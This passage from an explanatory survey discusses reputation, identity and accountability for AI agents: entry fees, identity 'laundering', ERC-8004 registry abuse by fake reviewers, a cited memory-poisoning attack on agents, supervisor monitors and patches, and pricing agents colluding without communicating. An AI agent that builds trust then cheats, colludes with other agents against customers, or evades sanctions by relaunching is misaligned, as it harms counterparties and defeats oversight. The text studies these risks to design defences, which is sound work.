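If players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), q must be at least about 0.58. Each defection against a newcomer lowers the pair's combined score from 2 to 1, so the average player loses about 0.53 of a maximum lifetime score of 10 to these dues. If players stay for only five rounds, the loss rises from 5 to 11 per cent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population with occasional mistakes. Established players must be better off than newcomers, or they would keep changing names. Exploiting newcomers creates that gap with the least waste because part of what a newcomer loses goes to the other player.

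### Charging for a name

An entry fee can replace the dues. Suppose the backup owners again have a discount factor of 0.9, and everyone trusts a newcomer as soon as it has paid. An owner that deletes its partner's files scores 5 instead of 3, then pays the fee again in the next round to return under a new name. A fee of 2/0.9, or about 2.22, cancels the gain.

An owner that joins to cheat once and never comes back is harder to deter. It earns 5 by cheating and would earn 1 by staying out, so the fee has to be at least 4. Honest owners gain only 2 a round by taking part, so they need three rounds to recover that fee, and anyone who wants storage for only a round or two stays away.

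Friedman and Resnick were more worried about differences in wealth. In their example, players stay for ten rounds on average, and wealthy players feel the loss of money a hundredth as strongly as poor ones. To stop a wealthy player from gaining 1 by defecting and returning, the entry fee must be at least about 111, but membership is worth at most 10 to a poor player. A refundable deposit would be easier on honest members but, unlike an entry fee, would require someone to judge who defected.

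They also proposed a way to avoid fees. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one special name for each area of activity, and others distrust anybody who uses an ordinary name. The intermediary can certify the name without seeing it, using a technique called a blind signature, so users remain anonymous. The intermediary must be able to tell whether two applicants are different people. It has no such check for AI agents, so it would have to issue names to their operators, and an operator's thousand agents would share one record.

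### What a record says about an agent that can change

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, describe a language-model agent as an assembly of a model, its instructions, its memory, its tools and the software that runs it. An operator can replace each part separately without changing the agent's registered name or wallet address. The operator can therefore earn good ratings with one configuration and then quietly substitute another. It can also abandon a name with bad ratings, or copy a trusted agent, modify the copy and benefit from the resemblance. Hu and colleagues call all three practices "laundering".

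How much a record is still worth depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the old record still predicts |
|---|---|
| Somebody runs a second copy | How the copy will handle similar tasks, until its instructions or memory diverge |
| The provider updates the model | Little about the agent's errors, more about whether its operator pays its debts |
| The operator rewrites the instructions | The operator's honesty, if the same operator wrote the old ones |
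| A new owner takes over | Perhaps the agent's skill, but not whether it will keep its promises |

The same distinctions help determine whom to penalise for a defection. Most agents rely on three families of models, so penalising the model would hurt many operators who had nothing to do with the offence. Recording the defection against the model is still useful as a warning about shared weaknesses. Penalising the running instance achieves little, because its operator can delete it and start an identical one.

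The operator is usually the right target for penalties, because deterrence works on whoever chooses the protocol, and the operator chooses the agent's configuration and owns the money. This holds even if an outsider hijacked the agent, provided the operator could have secured it better. Hu and colleagues cite one attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with 98.2 per cent success. Deterrence fails when nobody can find the operator.

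### The case against reputation for AI agents

Hu and colleagues go further and argue that reputation cannot govern these agents at all. They list eight preconditions: a lasting identity, consistent behaviour, repeated dealings, memory, observable conduct, sensitivity to sanctions, names that are hard to replace, and others who learn from seeing an offender punished. They argue that humans roughly meet these conditions because a person has one body that persists and suffers. A language-model agent can lose its memory, change its character with its instructions and exist in thousands of copies. A good score may even do harm by creating false confidence, because an agent could complete thousands of small honest deals in a few hours and then cheat on a large one.

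They prefer to constrain agents in advance. Cryptography would bind an agent's name to its exact configuration, so any change would reset its record. Monitors would compare the agent's actions with its declared purpose, and the system would automatically restrict or stop the agent if its actions didn't match that purpose.

Defenders of reputation reply that the equilibrium arguments don't require anyone to suffer, only that whoever picks the protocol prefers a higher payoff. They also point to Dasgupta and Musolesi's reinforcement learners, which came to cooperate under reliable punishment without having bodies, and to companies, which have no bodies either but guard their reputations. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's owners and employees bear the consequences, but so does an agent's operator if it can be identified.

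They accept that holding operators responsible works today, but expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents through long chains and as some agents come to support themselves with no owner. Agents can still refuse to deal with any agent that has no answerable operator, just as Friedman and Resnick's players distrust ordinary names. The proposal to bind names to configurations also keeps much of what it is meant to replace, since it makes records trustworthy again. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a change to a configuration. If an agent's memory is included, the record may reset after every conversation, and if only the model counts, an operator can rewrite the instructions unnoticed.

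The critique is strongest against records attached only to a name, with no verified operator or configuration. Records in the best-studied public registry for AI agents are close to this.

### ERC-8004 on paper and in use

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a standard drafted in August 2025 for agents from different organisations that have no existing trust in one another. It defines three blockchain registries. One gives each agent an identity, one collects feedback from clients, and one records independent checks, such as a validator rerunning the agent's work.

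A later revision of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* makes an agent's identity a token that its owner can transfer. The token points to a file describing the agent, which the owner can update. Feedback attaches to the token's number, so anyone who buys the token also gets its ratings. The revision acknowledges that the registry remains open to Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many fake identities, and leaves it to others to build systems for rating the reviewers.

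*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how people used the registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
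| Rated agents with no feedback left once the fakes are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are therefore placeholders, and on two of the three chains most ratings come entirely from suspect reviewers. The third registry, for independent checks, had no confirmed deployment on any of these chains.

The deployed contracts stop an agent's registered owner and operators from rating it, but anyone else can, even without having dealt with it. The contracts also set no common scale, so some reviewers enter a mark out of 5, some a mark out of 100, and some the agent's revenue in dollars. A simple average of these numbers is easy to manipulate. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single new rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero. A median would resist one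 extreme rating, but not a large number of fake ones, which are affordable at these prices.

Hu and colleagues cite a proof that no useful reputation score can resist fake identities if it treats all agents symmetrically. *AgentValve* (2026) limits how much money fakes can put at risk instead of seeking a universal score. Honest agents extend limited amounts of trust to agents they know. If they extend 50 units in total to a dishonest agent and everyone connected through it, the group can access only 50 units, even if that agent invents a thousand accomplices. Strangers without these connections have to start small, which is another form of dues.

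### Tying agents to organisations

Official work on agent identity has focused far more on who is responsible for an agent than on how well it has behaved. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project would examine logs that trace an action to the agent that took it, and then to the human who authorized the agent. It would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which many websites use to let one service act on a user's behalf.

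Such logs would identify an operator who can be held to account, which ERC-8004 does not do, but a stranger could not learn from them whether that operator keeps its promises. The work is still at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a November conference talk, lists next steps for NIST after the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

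The Australian government's industry department commissioned a broader analysis from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share.

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can control the whole.
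- In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority.

Most of the protocols with proven guarantees need a known list of members, so they belong in the federated tier. In the open tier, a victim may not even know which organisation to complain to. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk and list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on, but they make no policy recommendations.

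### Adaptive accountability

Even when agents have reliable names, harm may come from many of them at once, with no single message to serve as proof. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a method for tracing such harm and intervening while the system is running. An extended version, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025), gives the details.

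Each agent sends a short record of every step to a tamper-evident log. A supervisor then tests which events help to predict later ones and links them into chains of apparent influence. A chain of k links has a weight of 0.8ᵏ, and an agent's responsibility for an outcome is its share of the total weight. If one chain connects A to the outcome in one link and another connects B to it in two, their weights are 0.8 and 0.64, so A bears 56 per cent of the responsibility and B 44 per cent. The links are only statistical evidence of influence, which is much weaker than a signed contradiction.

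The supervisor intervenes when a measure of harm stays above its normal level. At each step it adds the excess beyond a set tolerance to a running total, which never falls below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose inequality among the agents is normally 0.30, the tolerance is 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. If inequality rises to 0.45, the total grows by 0.10 a step and the alarm comes after five steps. A brief spike to that level would not trigger an alarm. The threshold adjusts automatically to keep false alarms near a chosen rate.

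After an alarm, the agents most responsible first lose some of their reward for 25 steps. Repeat offenders receive a software patch that blocks the forbidden actions. If the supervisor suspects collusion, it can also weaken the communication links between the agents involved.

Alqithami tested the method in two simulated games, across 324 combinations of settings. It reduced violations in 96 per cent of those combinations, by a median of 11.9 per cent, with almost no change in total reward. When some agents turned malicious partway through a run of 2,000 steps, the median delay before an alarm was 71 steps. With a tenth of the agents malicious, the agent ranked most responsible was the right one in 97 per cent of the cases that had a score.

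Comparing the parts separately is more revealing. The next table shows how often interactions broke the rule against taking too much of a shared resource when no malicious agents were present.

| Agents | No intervention | Penalties only | Patches only | Full method | Fixed limit for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0 |
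| 100 | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0 |

Penalties alone had almost no effect, although Alqithami concludes that local penalties are sufficient. All the improvement came from patches that took the choice away from the agent. Removing the responsibility scores eliminated the improvement, so the tracing mattered for deciding which agents to patch. With 500 agents, the full method reduced violations by only 1.5 per cent.

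According to the original paper's abstract, the method prevents harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90 per cent of configurations. In the extended version, most configurations improve, but violations remain common. A fixed limit on every agent eliminated violations and produced a higher total reward, but designers can set such a limit only if they know in advance which actions to forbid. Patching also requires access to the agent's software, which an organisation has for its own agents but a competitor would have little reason to grant. The method therefore best suits singular governance, or a federation whose members agree to let a supervisor control their agents.

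### How the same tools sustain a cartel

Sellers that agree to keep prices high face the same problem as the backup owners. Suppose two sellers each earn 3 at the high price and 1 in a price war, while a seller that secretly undercuts the other earns 5. As with the owners, the more defections they detect, the less patient they need to be to sustain the agreement. A better shared record therefore helps the sellers keep prices high, and their customers pay more.

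*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists strong internal monitoring and credible punishment among the conditions for stable collusion. Agents can collude without an explicit agreement. In a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues, cited in the paper, independent learning agents set prices above the competitive level without communicating.

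Idowu and colleagues review how human institutions fight cartels and suggest equivalents for AI agents. They support these proposals with other people's studies, and some parts have been tested more than others.

- **Sanctions.** A platform can reduce a colluding agent's reward, remove some of its tools or exclude it. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, pricing agents colluded less as the penalty for above-average prices rose, and hardly at all when it was large.
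- **Leniency.** The first agent to leave a cartel and report it escapes punishment. Under a rule that Banerjee proposed, a platform would top up the income of a seller that cuts its price first, if the others then start a price war against it. In the example above, a guarantee of 3 would mean that a seller loses nothing by undercutting.
- **Monitoring.** Separate overseer agents look for suspicious patterns in prices and messages, and some audits come at random so that agents cannot prepare for them.
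- **Market design.** Sealed bids, delayed or aggregated price data and a steady supply of new competitors make it harder for a cartel to notice cheating.
- **Governance.** Independent auditors review the system, operators disclose how they built their agents, and humans can shut it down.

A bounty for reporting collusion also rewards false reports. An operator can respond to a sanction by relaunching a slightly altered model under a new name. Agents built on the same model may set similar prices without any agreement, so similar behaviour is poor evidence of collusion.

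Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving agents temporary names that change over time, so that cartel partners cannot recognise one another. But this would also prevent the victim of a broken promise from recognising the agent that broke it. Buyers need to know whether a seller delivered what it promised, while a cartel needs to know what each member charged, so it may help to separate these records. A platform could publish delivery records under permanent names and keep detailed prices for an overseer. That would protect honest trade without helping cartels monitor their members, as long as the overseer keeps the prices secret and sellers cannot learn them another way.
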